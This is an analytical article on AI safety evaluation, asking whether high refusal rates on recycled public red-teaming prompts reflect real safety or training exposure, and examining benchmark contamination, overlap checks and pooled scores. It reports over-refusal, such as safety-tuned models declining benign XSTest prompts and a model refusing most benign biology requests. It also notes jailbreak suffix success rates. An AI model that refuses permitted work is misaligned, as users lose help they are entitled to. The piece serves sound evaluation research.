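# Do high refusal rates on reused public red-teaming prompts show safety or prior exposure?

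## Public harmful prompts, refusal training and exposure

A red-teaming prompt is a request written to test whether an AI model will help with something harmful. Researchers gather such prompts into public datasets, send them to a language model and measure the share it declines, called the refusal rate. Papers and product documents commonly present this rate as a measure of safety. Many of the best-known prompts have been online since 2023, and newer benchmarks keep reusing them. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 59 safety datasets from 2024, 34 of which took some or all of their prompts from older datasets. Developers can also train models on public prompts. A high refusal rate may therefore reflect training on those requests or close variants, and be weak evidence of how the model would respond to new ones.

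AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful instructions published in July 2023. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that, when given these prompts in plain form, Qwen3-8B, a small model Alibaba released in 2025, refused 98.3% and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, refused 99.4%. The paper that introduced AdvBench tested Llama-2-Chat, so that model's training had ended before the prompts were public. Qwen3-8B came out almost two years later, and we can't tell from its score whether its training data contained them. We also can't tell from either model's score how it would respond to an unpublished harmful request. Not every model refuses nearly all of these prompts, since DeepSeek-7B-Chat refused only 57.3% of them.

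### Two prompt sets from 2023

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built AdvBench to study attacks that make chatbots answer requests they normally decline. Such research needs requests that chatbots refuse when asked plainly, because otherwise a harmful answer would not be evidence that the attack worked. Blunt requests suit this well. The team wrote 50 examples and had an uncensored language model generate more in the same style. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, call the whole set hand-curated, which is hard to reconcile with the original account. The prompts cover malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation, with no formal categories.

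A typical AdvBench item is one short command that names the offence, often as a request for a tutorial or step-by-step instructions. *Intent Laundering* (2026) counts the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, a later set of harmful requests, and finds an unusually high density of openly incriminating ones, such as "commit identity theft". Real wrongdoers seldom write like that. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) said that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. If that is right, 520 refusals provide much less evidence than 520 independent tests would. Researchers nonetheless adopted AdvBench as a plain refusal test. Young and Moody report that safety-trained models refused close to 100% of the bare prompts in the original study.

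Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built *Do-Not-Answer* as an open, inexpensive test of whether a model's safeguards work, at a time when the large companies kept their own prompt sets private. They asked GPT-4 for 10 to 20 questions on each of 61 kinds of risk. GPT-4 tended to decline, so they gave it an invented chat history in which it had already started to list such questions. They then filled templates with the names of people, groups and organisations, and reworked or dropped questions that a model could answer harmlessly, such as "How can I scare someone?" That left 939 questions in five areas: private or sensitive information, malicious use, discrimination and toxic language, misinformation, and unhealthy reliance on a chatbot. Many are far milder than AdvBench's commands, such as requests for a dirty joke or for help reading blood test results.

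The questions in Do-Not-Answer were new to all six models that Wang and colleagues first tested. They were fresh prompts, meaning requests written after a model's training data were fixed, or kept unpublished, so that the model cannot have trained on them. Llama 2 gave 3 harmful responses out of 939, ChatGPT 14, Claude 16, GPT-4 23, Vicuna 52 and ChatGLM2 85. Even ChatGLM2's responses were 90.9% harmless. The test was therefore easy from the start, and models could score near the top without prior exposure to it, so a high score alone does not show contamination.

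### How models learn to refuse, and how researchers count it

Safety tuning trains a pretrained model to decline harmful requests. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and afterwards it can continue a harmful request as readily as any other text. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations that include refusals of harmful requests, which raises the probability of the refusal's words given the request. Because all requests pass through the same weights, the model also becomes more likely to refuse requests with similar wording or meaning. A safety test should measure how far this effect extends. In a further stage, people or other models compare or grade alternative responses, and training favours the ones they rate higher.

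Developers also mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add safety data between pretraining and fine-tuning. When they trained Qwen3-4B on unsafe prompts alone, its attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model fulfils, fell to zero, but the model also began to refuse many harmless requests and did worse on general tasks. A mix with 25% unsafe prompts gave the best balance.

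Refusals are hard to count reliably. Early methods searched responses for stock phrases. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) follows the AdvBench paper in marking a response as harmful unless it contains "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or a similar phrase, and a manual check found that 74 of 80 labels were correct. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found an apology in more than 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models of early 2024, but in only 0–4% by early 2026. About 90% of refusals in its main sample of 16 models were still explicit, so a longer phrase list would catch many of them, but a list built around apologies would now count refusals that lack one as compliance.

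The usual replacement is a second language model that reads the request and labels the response. Li and colleagues use one that chooses between full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance, and its labels matched those of human coders on 95 of 100 responses. The label depends on what the response provides, because models sometimes state a refusal and then supply the requested material. In the AdvBench figures quoted earlier, Pangu-Embedded-7B-Think explicitly refused 86.2% of the prompts, but the judge rated only 75.0% of its responses safe, so at least 11% of its responses must have contained a refusal and still been unsafe.

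A response can also be safe without refusing. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into six types and treated five as generally harmless: declining, rebutting the premise, giving both sides, answering with a disclaimer, and claiming ignorance or inability. Only following the instruction directly counted as harmful. OpenAI has since moved its training in this direction. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method, used for GPT-5, that rewards a model for helping as far as it safely can, and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 Instant accordingly reports scores for whether responses avoid disallowed content. The attack success rate equals one minus the refusal rate only when a judge must label every response as either a refusal or a successful attack. Comparisons between papers that ignore this can be off by several points, even without any effect from prior exposure.

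### Forms of exposure

Exposure means any use of a test prompt, or a close variant, to train a model or to choose between versions of it. The forms below are ordered from the most direct contact with the test prompt to the least, but this order may not match the size of their effects.

The closest form of exposure is the exact prompt paired with a refusal in the tuning data, which can happen unintentionally. *SORRY-Bench*, a refusal benchmark with 440 base prompts, and the training corpus of *PsychoSafe* (2026) both draw on public safety datasets. *PsychoSafe* is unusually useful because it discloses that 37 of the 440 prompts (8.4%) were also in its model's training split.

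Prompts can also appear in pretraining text, with or without a response. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists how test items generally get into training data: scraped copies of the benchmark's files, blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce the items, instruction-tuning sets that include them, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. A list of harmful requests without responses teaches a model their wording but does not obviously teach it to refuse them, and a web page that reproduces a successful attack might teach it to comply.

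Paraphrases and derived prompts are harder to detect. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) used prompts from AdvBench and four other public sets to generate harmful scenarios for training a defence, and also used a subset of AdvBench in its experiments. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count a rephrased test item as direct contamination because withholding the test would have prevented it. They cite earlier work in which rephrased items evaded filters for matching word sequences and raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level on the affected tests. A paraphrase paired with a refusal may well change a model's behaviour more than the original prompt would if it appeared in a web crawl without a response.

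Training on other prompts from the same category of harm is a still more distant form of exposure. *HARC* (2026) compares its defence with a baseline whose training data share topics, but no exact prompts, with the test. Zhao and colleagues trained on several public safety sets, including SALAD-Bench, which pools older datasets, and tested on AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer after excluding the evaluation examples. Llama 2 is another example, since Wang and colleagues note that Meta had collected a large private set of safety prompts on crime, hate and unqualified advice. Anyone teaching a model to recognise a kind of harm would use examples of it, so it would be odd to call this cheating. The overlap becomes a problem when the training examples share a format with the test. Angulo and colleagues call this distributional contamination, in which a new test item follows a template already used in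 training.

The last form of exposure is selection, in which no test prompt enters training. A team trains several versions of a model, scores each on a benchmark and keeps the best. Part of the best version's lead will be luck on those particular prompts, and that part tends to grow as the team tries more versions. Zhao and colleagues compared data mixes by benchmark score, as almost every developer does. Repeated use also makes a test less informative. OpenAI reported with GPT-5 that its models were so close to perfect on its older set of disallowed requests that the set no longer gave a useful signal, though real improvement could also produce that pattern.

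Outsiders can rarely tell which of these forms applies. Angulo and colleagues argue that for models whose weights are private, the truthful entry for direct contamination is often "unknown".

### Three explanations of a high score

A model may refuse almost every prompt in a public set for any of three reasons. In item memorization, it refuses each prompt because that prompt or a near copy was in its training data, but it still complies with similar new requests. In cue learning, it reacts to alarming words or a familiar sentence pattern, whether or not the request is harmful. In category generalization, the only one of the three that counts as safety, it refuses new harmful requests of the same kind, however they are worded.

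An invented bookshop chatbot separates them. Its owner does not want it to spoil detective novels, and trains it to refuse the request "Reveal the murderer in *The Lantern House*." Each explanation then predicts a different pattern of responses:

| Request | Item memorization | Cue learning | Category generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the murderer in *The Lantern House*. | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
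| Tell me who the murderer is in *The Glass Ferry*. | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| By the last page of *The Glass Ferry*, was I right to suspect the doctor? | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| Which history book explains how fingerprints first convicted a murderer? | Answers | Refuses | Answers |

Recycled prompts are those that a newer test takes unchanged or lightly edited from an older public set. A benchmark of recycled prompts consists largely of requests like the one in the first row, for which all three explanations predict the same result. Real models will usually show some mixture of the three, which can vary by category of harm.

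Cue learning occurs in practice. *AlphaAlign* (2025) describes "refusal shortcuts", in which a model memorizes trigger patterns instead of reasoning about the harm, and AdvBench's prompts contain many words that could serve as triggers. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of one reasoning model. Both handled direct harmful requests safely 100% of the time, but that score did not reveal how often they refused harmless ones. They refused 41.2% and 36.4% of the harmless but unsafe-looking prompts in XSTest, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

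However, when *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) modernised the prompts of an older benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the maximum on both versions, while the average score across 14 models fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why a leaked refusal test differs from a leaked mathematics test

Each problem in a mathematics test has its own answer, so memorizing some answers doesn't help with the other problems. If 50 of 500 problems leak into training, a model that memorizes them gains at most those 50. Investigators can look for memorization by checking whether the model does better on the leaked problems than on new ones of equal difficulty.

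The desired response to nearly every prompt in a harmful-prompt set is the same: refusal. Training on 50 leaked prompts paired with refusals, for example, can therefore raise the refusal rate across a 500-prompt set, even if the model recalls none of them individually. In the overlap disclosed in *PsychoSafe*, recall of the 37 shared prompts could account for at most 8.4 percentage points of the refusal rate, but the same training can also raise refusal on the other 403. Deleting the 37 and rescoring would remove only the first effect. Similarly, a developer's statement that no test prompt appeared in training, even if true, rules out item memorization but does not rule out cue learning.

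Another weakness of testing only with harmful prompts is that a model that refuses every instruction would beat all others, as Wang and colleagues concede about their own test. Current models can come close to refusing everything in some fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biological research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 100% of the borderline requests under the baseline wording and 91.7% of the benign ones. Its refusals of the borderline requests could pass for good judgement on their own, and only the benign requests show how little it discriminated between the two. A refusal rate on AdvBench includes no benign requests for comparison.

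## How merged safety benchmarks reuse older prompts

A merged benchmark pools prompts from several earlier datasets under one set of harm categories. Researchers build these benchmarks because older datasets categorize harm differently, or not at all, which makes their results hard to compare by category. Merging also covers more topics than any one source does. However, it carries old prompts into a new test, where a single score covers both those prompts and any the team wrote itself. Merged benchmarks are getting larger. *RedBench* (2026), for example, combines 37 datasets into 29,362 samples.

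### SALAD-Bench

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) built *SALAD-Bench* to be a broader and harder test than existing ones. They argued that current models already handled older harmful questions safely about 99% of the time, and cited Do-Not-Answer as an example. They still took questions from Do-Not-Answer and six other public sources, including AdvBench and Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming transcripts, in which people tried to talk the company's models into harmful answers.

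The team also needed new questions to fill a scheme of 66 narrow categories, which range from malware to age stereotyping. Ordinary GPT models tend to refuse to write such questions, so the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 500 harmful question-and-answer pairs until it would write them. They then gave it the name of each category and asked for varied questions.

To remove duplicates from the pool, the team combined a hashing method with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place sentences of similar meaning close together. This step could catch rewordings as well as copies. A model trained on safety judgements then scored each question for harmfulness, and the team dropped those that scored below a threshold. Three open language models assigned the public questions to categories, and the team kept a label only if all three agreed. Four of the paper's authors checked a sample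 of 458 questions. They agreed with 94.3% of the category labels and judged 96.7% of the questions unsafe.

An appendix gives the origin of the 21,318 questions that remained:

| Source | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 15,433 | 72.4% |
| HH-harmless | 4,184 | 19.6% |
| HH-red-team | 659 | 3.1% |
| AdvBench | 359 | 1.7% |
| Multilingual | 230 | 1.1% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 189 | 0.9% |
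| ToxicChat | 129 | 0.6% |
| Do Anything Now | 93 | 0.4% |
| GPTFuzzer | 42 | 0.2% |

Recycled prompts therefore make up 27.6% of the set, with AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer together accounting for only 2.6%. About one in five of Do-Not-Answer's 939 questions were kept, which is consistent with many of them being mild. The paper's main text reports at least 200 questions in each of 66 categories, but the appendix lists 65 categories, with 964 questions on theft and 86 on trade affairs.

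HH, the largest public source in SALAD-Bench, deserves more attention than AdvBench. The name appears to refer to the "helpful and harmless" conversations that Anthropic released in 2022 as data for training assistants. If so, almost a fifth of SALAD-Bench came from material originally meant for safety tuning. Nobody outside the companies that made the tested models can say which ones were trained on it, but exposure is more likely than for a set published only as a test.

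Li, Dong and colleagues tested 36 models and broke down the safety rates by domain, task and category, but not by source. The closest comparison is a table of attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which lists results for 50 AdvBench prompts beside those for a selection of SALAD-Bench's own questions. With no attack, the model gave harmful responses to none of the AdvBench prompts and to 1.5% of the SALAD-Bench questions, apparently 3 out of 200. That difference is too small to mean anything, because a model with a true failure rate of 1.5% would get through 50 prompts without a failure about 47% of the time.

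At least one of a set of ready-made adversarial suffixes (strings of text appended to a request) produced a harmful response for 94% of the AdvBench prompts, compared with 42% of SALAD-Bench's questions. But the team had picked the SALAD-Bench questions partly because models often refused them and attacks on them often failed. Neither comparison can separate the effect of a prompt's age from the effect of how it was selected.

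### SORRY-Bench

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) designed *SORRY-Bench* more for balance across topics than for size. They gathered 3,656 prompts from ten earlier datasets and found that fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were overrepresented. These were nearly three times as common as self-harm, for example. GPT-4 sorted the prompts into a draft list of categories. Four of the authors then read the prompts that did not fit and revised the list, repeating this until they had 44 categories.

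For SORRY-Bench, nine collectors each took about five categories and assembled ten prompts per category, 440 in all. They drew on 3,656 older prompts. A collector could use one unchanged, edit it, or, if there weren't enough, write a new one with help from a search engine or an AI assistant. According to SORRY-Bench's survey of earlier work, three of its sources (HEx-PHI, StrongREJECT and FFT) had drawn partly on older datasets, so a prompt could have appeared in two datasets before reaching SORRY-Bench.

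The collectors' instructions also changed the prompts, because each had to be specific, have a clear unsafe purpose and take the form of a command. The team added reworded versions in 20 other styles, but the base set contains only commands. Xie and colleagues point out that all of AdvBench's prompts are commands too. A newly written SORRY-Bench prompt can therefore contain a request found in no earlier dataset but still use a sentence form that models have been exposed to many times. This is close to what Angulo and colleagues call distributional contamination, and a check for copied text will not detect it.

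Xie and colleagues checked for copied text and found that only 26 of the 440 prompts (5.9%) are identical to one in the bank. They also measured word overlap and found that 75 prompts (17%) overlap by more than 80% with an earlier prompt. Since identical prompts overlap completely, the 75 should include the 26, which leaves 49 lightly edited ones. On average, a prompt overlaps by 44.5% with its closest match in the bank. The team concluded that a substantial part of the benchmark is new or heavily altered, which may be true, but the overlap figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem.

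### What word overlap misses

The measure is Jaccard similarity. Treat each prompt as a set of words, A and B, ignoring order and repetition. Then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of words the prompts share, divided by the number of different words in the two together. For every SORRY-Bench prompt, the team computed this against each prompt in the bank and kept the highest value.

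The invented prompts "Write a fake doctor's note for school" and "Write a fake sick note for work" have seven words each. They share five (write, a, fake, note, for) and contain nine different words between them, so their similarity is 5/9, or 56%. The table compares the first prompt with the second and three others.

| Compared with "Write a fake doctor's note for school" | Shared words | Different words in total | Jaccard |
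|---|---|---|---|
| Write a fake sick note for work | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Forge a letter that excuses my absence from class | 1 | 15 | 7% |
| Write a fake doctor's note for school, dated last Tuesday, that blames a stomach bug and names our local clinic | 7 | 19 | 37% |
| Spot a fake doctor's note for school | 6 | 8 | 75% |

The forged-letter prompt is nearly the same request in other words, but its overlap is close to zero. The long version contains the whole original but scores only 37%, because every added detail enlarges the total. This matters for SORRY-Bench, whose collectors had instructions to make prompts more specific, because an old prompt with three new clauses would look largely original. The last row has the highest overlap of the four, even though one changed verb turns the request into something a school secretary might ask.

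Two prompts of equal length at the reported average similarity of 44.5% would share about 62% of their words. Xie and colleagues take the average to mean that less than half of the words in a typical prompt overlap with any earlier one, but Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in both prompts together. If two prompts have n distinct words each and share s of them, the similarity is s/(2n − s), and setting this to 0.445 gives s ≈ 0.62n. The figure still does not show heavy copying, because some of the shared words will be ones like "a" and "write", and some overlap is bound to occur by chance when each prompt is compared with 3,656 others.

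The 80% threshold is strict in the same way. Replacing one word in a prompt of nine different words lowers the similarity to 8/10, or exactly 80%, which does not count as "more than 80%". The 75 prompts above the threshold are thus mostly copies or very light edits, and an unknown number of the other 365 are old requests in new wording. Notes from the collectors on which prompts came from the bank would have shown reuse more reliably than any calculation on the finished text.

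In a list of limitations, Xie and colleagues warn that developers may include SORRY-Bench in future training data, perhaps by accident, and overfit to it. They say they do not know whether contamination will become as serious for safety tests as it is for tests of ability. They propose a private split, a part of the benchmark that they would never publish, but leave it for future work. Their warning does not cover models that had already trained on the ten datasets in the bank.

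SORRY-Bench's own prompts were also at risk of entering later training data. The dataset is behind an access gate to limit misuse, but the paper prints one prompt from every category, so anyone who reads or scrapes it has 44 of the 440. *PsychoSafe*'s training split contains 37 SORRY-Bench prompts, more than the 26 that SORRY-Bench had copied exactly from its bank.

### JailbreakBench, UnifiedBench and HELM Safety

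*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has a source field for each of its 100 harmful requests, which span ten categories. Eighteen requests come from AdvBench, 27 come from HarmBench or a related 2023 competition, and 55 were new. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that have illegally used donations for personal gain. When the benchmark came out, a tester could have compared refusal rates on the 45 older requests and the 55 new ones, and used the harmless requests to check whether the model was simply reacting to the topic.

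That opportunity ended when Chao and colleagues published everything, including a growing archive of attack prompts, which they suggested as a starting dataset for training models to resist attacks. Each archived attack is built around one of the 100 requests, so a developer who followed the suggestion would train on material derived from the test. Such training is a reasonable way to make models more robust, but it also means that a later model's score on the 55 "original" requests is weak evidence of how it handles unseen ones.

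In *UnifiedBench*, De Sá, de Senna and colleagues (2026) merged JailbreakBench with older sets it had drawn from. The merged set has 810 prompts, made up of all 520 from AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench, 80 from JailbreakBench and 10 new ones. They left out 20 JailbreakBench requests as duplicates of prompts in the other two sets, but JailbreakBench's own labels give a fuller history, attributing 45 requests to older sources. Some of the other 25 may come from the competition, and others may have been changed enough that the search for duplicates missed them.

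UnifiedBench also keeps a source column, but its results show that such a column is of little use when the new prompts differ in kind from the reused ones. The team tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B on ten prompts from each of seven categories. Human reviewers found seven violations in each model's 70 responses. For each model, four of the seven were in Compliance, the category for which the team had written its ten new prompts. The violation rate was therefore 40% in Compliance and 5% across the other 60 prompts.

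This result doesn't establish a large drop in safety on fresh prompts, because the fresh prompts also covered a different subject. Compliance covers matters such as a shop's chatbot discussing competitors or expressing political opinions, which are not harmful in themselves and which general safety training may never have targeted. The rate is also imprecise because it is based on only ten prompts.

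HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reuses Anthropic's red-team transcripts, the same body of work that SALAD-Bench drew on. According to AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a catalogue entry from another Stanford group, the leaderboard uses them as a fixed set of 995 items, for which the entry lists 81 test subjects. In the original project, people attacked 12 configurations of Anthropic's own models and could adapt their attacks to the answers, which isn't possible with fixed prompts.

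AIMS marks the test as saturated, meaning that scores are now too close together near the top to separate models well. Prior exposure, better safety tuning or the loss of a live attacker could have caused this.

### How recycled items move a pooled score

Suppose that 70% of a benchmark's prompts are recycled and a model refuses 98% of them, while it refuses 80% of the fresh ones. Its pooled refusal rate is

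0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 80% = 68.6% + 24.0% = 92.6%

A reader who sees only the 92.6% refusal rate would expect about 7 failures in 100 new requests, but the better estimate is 20. The error equals the recycled share multiplied by the old–new gap, which is a model's refusal rate on recycled prompts minus its rate on fresh ones. Here that is 0.70 × 18, or 12.6 percentage points.

Pooling also shrinks differences between models. If a second model refuses 98% of the recycled prompts but only 60% of the fresh ones, its pooled rate is 86.6%. The two models then differ by 6 points on the leaderboard, even though they differ by 20 points on fresh prompts.

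How much this matters depends on the mix. The next table keeps the invented rates of 98% and 80% and applies them to the real composition of each benchmark at its release:

| Benchmark, and what counts as recycled | Recycled share | Pooled refusal rate | Points above the fresh rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, identical prompts only | 5.9% | 81.1% | 1.1 |
| SORRY-Bench, over 80% word overlap | 17.0% | 83.1% | 3.1 |
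| SALAD-Bench, all public sources | 27.6% | 85.0% | 5.0 |
| JailbreakBench, labelled as older | 45.0% | 88.1% | 8.1 |
| UnifiedBench, all but the ten new prompts | 98.8% | 97.8% | 17.8 |

The same arithmetic can also support a high score. In the worst case, every failure fell on a fresh prompt, so the safety rate on fresh prompts must be at least 1 − (1 − P)/(1 − w), where P is the pooled safety rate and w is the recycled share. On SALAD-Bench's plain questions, Claude 2 had a safety rate of 99.77%, so about 49 of its 21,318 responses were unsafe. Even if all 49 were responses to generated questions, Claude 2 handled about 99.7% of those questions safely. For GPT-4, with a safety rate of 93.49%, the minimum is 91.0%.

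Both models date from 2023, before SALAD-Bench was public, so they can't have memorized its generated questions. Their high scores in that test did not come from recycled items. Cue learning remains possible, because a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 may well have written questions that resemble older public ones. For UnifiedBench, ten new prompts are too few for the calculation to give a useful minimum.

More time for exposure does not always bring more refusals, either. Xie and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B fulfilled 12% of SORRY-Bench's requests, while its successor, Llama-3-70B, fulfilled 35%. On SALAD-Bench, the safety rate fell from 96.2% to 84.5% between the same two models. The old public prompts had more time to enter the newer model's training data, yet it complied more often. Meta may have chosen to make it less cautious, and such a change can easily outweigh any effect of exposure.

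### Source labels and publication dates

Whether a prompt is new depends on the model being tested. SALAD-Bench's 15,433 generated questions were new to Claude 2, but they have been public since early 2024, and Zhao and colleagues have since used SALAD-Bench as training data. The whole benchmark could now be in the training data of a model trained today. A useful label would give each prompt's source and the date it first became public, so that testers could separate old prompts from new ones for each model.

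Comparing scores across whole benchmarks is a poor way to test for prior exposure because the benchmarks differ in their judges, settings and categories. Xie and colleagues set published scores from several benchmarks side by side but warn strongly against comparing them directly. Vicuna-7B fulfilled 35% of SORRY-Bench's requests and gave unsafe responses to 56% of SALAD-Bench's, while the rates for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 were 67% and 20%.

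Old and new prompts should also be compared within a single category, because refusal rates vary widely between categories. Across the 56 models in SORRY-Bench, the average fulfilment rate was about 9–11% for harassment, sexual crimes and crimes against children, while most models readily gave legal advice. If the old prompts in a merged benchmark lean towards crime and the new ones towards advice, models will refuse the old ones more often even if they have seen none of the prompts before.

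With source labels, a tester could score older and newer prompts separately within a single category, such as fraud. JailbreakBench is too small for this because it has only ten requests per category. If four are old and six are new, a single response changes the refusal rate by 25 percentage points for the old requests or 17 for the new ones. SALAD-Bench has on average about 89 public and 234 generated questions per category, which is enough to detect a large gap in many categories. Its team had already counted the questions from each source and scored the models' responses, so a breakdown by source would have needed no further testing.

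## What happens when public prompts enter safety tuning

A prompt's publication date shows that a developer could have trained on it, but confirming that the developer did requires the training data, which only some developers publish.

### Where open tuning sets get their prompts

STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 examples for teaching reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to handle harmful requests. To build it, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) pooled 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 public datasets and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, then generated a response to each under a written safety policy. GPT-4o gave full marks to only 2,368 of the results, and the team cut these to 1,000 while keeping a spread of topics and sources.

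AdvBench is not one of the 18 datasets, but its prompts can enter through three of them. HEx-PHI's 300 prompts include some from AdvBench, UltraSafety's 3,000 include some expanded from AdvBench prompts, and SALAD-Bench includes prompts from both AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer. Wang, Tu and colleagues report that seven of the 18 datasets draw directly on Anthropic's red-team transcripts or related conversations, and that an eighth, PKU-SafeRLHF, does so through another dataset. They break down the final 1,000 examples only by immediate source, so the breakdown doesn't show how many began in AdvBench.

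*HARC* uses AdvBench to shape training without taking any training examples from it. The method measures two patterns in a model's internal activity, one associated with harmful content and one with refusal, and trains the model so that they occur together. The team measured these patterns with 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 harmless ones, and repeated the measurement every 200 training steps. The refusal examples came from another dataset.

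The HARC team then tested the model on JailbreakBench, which took 18 of its 100 requests from AdvBench. If the 300 prompts were drawn at random from AdvBench's 520, they would include about ten of those 18. The team checked its training corpora for contamination but doesn't mention checking the 300 prompts. The overlap probably had little effect on the results, since ten prompts would not change an average over 300 much.

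Developers of closed models generally do not publish their safety-tuning prompts, name any public datasets they included, or say which tests they filtered out. Wang, Tu and colleagues modelled STAR-1 on OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a training method that uses proprietary data. Any claim that a closed model has trained on AdvBench is therefore still a guess, even if a reasonable one.

### Overlap checks and their blind spots

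When training data are available, researchers can search them for test prompts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, train models to list possible harms before answering. They checked their training data against StrongREJECT, a test with 313 harmful prompts, using a method from earlier work on large language models:

1. Convert all the text to lower case, and remove punctuation and extra spaces.
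2. List every sequence of 13 consecutive words in the training data. There were 7.1 million different ones.
3. List the 13-word sequences in the test prompts.
4. Count the sequences that appear in both lists.

They found no matches, and concluded that memorization did not explain their safety gains.

A prompt with fewer than 13 words contains no 13-word sequence, so it can't produce a match even if the training data contain an exact copy. Many one-line AdvBench-style commands could be this short. Kim and colleagues don't report how many of the 313 prompts were long enough for the check to cover. The 7.1 million sequences are little reassurance, because they average roughly 240 per training conversation, and most of them probably come from the long responses rather than the users' prompts.

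Shorter sequences catch more copies but have other problems. The next table shows how many sequences from an invented nine-word test prompt, "Write a fake bad review of my neighbour's bakery", appear in four possible training prompts.

| Training prompt | 13-word sequences | 8-word sequences | 5-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a fake bad review of my neighbour's bakery | None to compare | 2 of 2 | 5 of 5 |
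| Write a fake nasty review of my neighbour's bakery | None to compare | 0 of 2 | 1 of 5 |
| Pretend to be a customer and trash the bakery next door | None to compare | 0 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| Did someone write a fake bad review of my neighbour's bakery? | None to compare | 2 of 2 | 5 of 5 |

Changing one word in the middle defeats the eight-word check, and a full rewording defeats all three. The last row is a false alarm, since a worried neighbour might ask that question.

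Such false alarms do occur. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) checked 6,532 test prompts against the tuning data of Tülu 3, an open model family. It removed any prompt with more than half of its tokens (words or parts of words) in eight-token sequences shared with a single training prompt, and searched separately for exact copies of prompts too short to contain such a sequence. Some short harmful test prompts matched harmless training prompts.

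The check and a follow-up step removed 240 prompts. All but 16 were built on templates that people had written to get around refusals, and some of those 16 were false alarms. Documented overlap with an open model's data can therefore be small. However, Tülu 3's developers used the same eight-token test to clean their training data, so copies that the test can detect should be rare.

Wang, Tu and colleagues used a broader check for STAR-1. They removed training prompts that shared an eight-word sequence with a test prompt, then those with similar vocabulary, giving rare words more weight. Finally, they compared sentence embeddings and removed prompts with a similarity above 0.7. This would catch the copied bakery prompt and very probably the edited one, but the full rewording might score above or below 0.7.

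Even a good filter on tuning data only prevents overlap with the tests it checks. The STAR-1 team filtered against the four tests they planned to use. *ThinkSafe* (2026) later tested STAR-1-tuned models on HarmBench, which is one of STAR-1's 18 sources but was not one of those four tests. Anyone who reuses a tuning set has to check again for overlap with each new test.

The HARC team reports that one baseline's training data share no exact prompts with the tests. This rules out verbatim copies, but an exact-match search would miss a prompt with a single word changed.

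Another option is to test whether scores fall on prompts that overlap less with the training data. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) studies methods that detect harmful prompts from a model's internal activity. Its training and test data came from the same collection of chats, so the team separately scored 412 test prompts that shared few word pairs with the training set and used styles of attack absent from it. On these, scores fell by 2–3 points on F1, a measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms. Familiarity seems to have helped only a little, and the unfamiliar prompts may have scored lower because they were harder. The study also measured detection rather than refusal, and a model can detect harm and still comply.

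### What a thousand examples can teach

A high score can still be meaningful despite exposure. Safety tuning is meant to generalize from training requests to new ones, and good evidence shows that it can do so with very little data. The idea dates back at least to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues. STAR-1's sources now include prompt sets from that study.

Wang, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned five reasoning models on STAR-1's 1,000 examples, going through the set five times. For an 8-billion-parameter model this took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. They used a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses safe or unsafe, to score the responses. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, were:

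| Test | Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Share of unsafe responses eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 36.1% | 99.0% | 98% |
| JailbreakBench | 37.0% | 98.0% | 97% |
| WildJailbreak | 50.0% | 87.6% | 75% |
| WildChat | 58.4% | 88.4% | 72% |

The team had removed close matches to all four tests, so memorizing individual prompts is unlikely to explain gains this large. WildChat is the most persuasive case because its prompts are toxic messages from real users' conversations, not requests written for a benchmark. The near-perfect scores are on the two sets of mostly direct requests, as cue learning would predict. But the other two tests may be harder, and WildJailbreak is a weaker test of novelty because some training prompts also came from it.

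In another experiment, they kept the prompts the same but removed the written reasoning from STAR-1's responses, leaving only the final answers, and trained the models again. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety rate was 79.2% without the reasoning and 93.3% with it. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rates were 54.1% and 90.3%. Both versions of each model were trained on the same harmful requests, so exposure to the prompts can't account for the difference.

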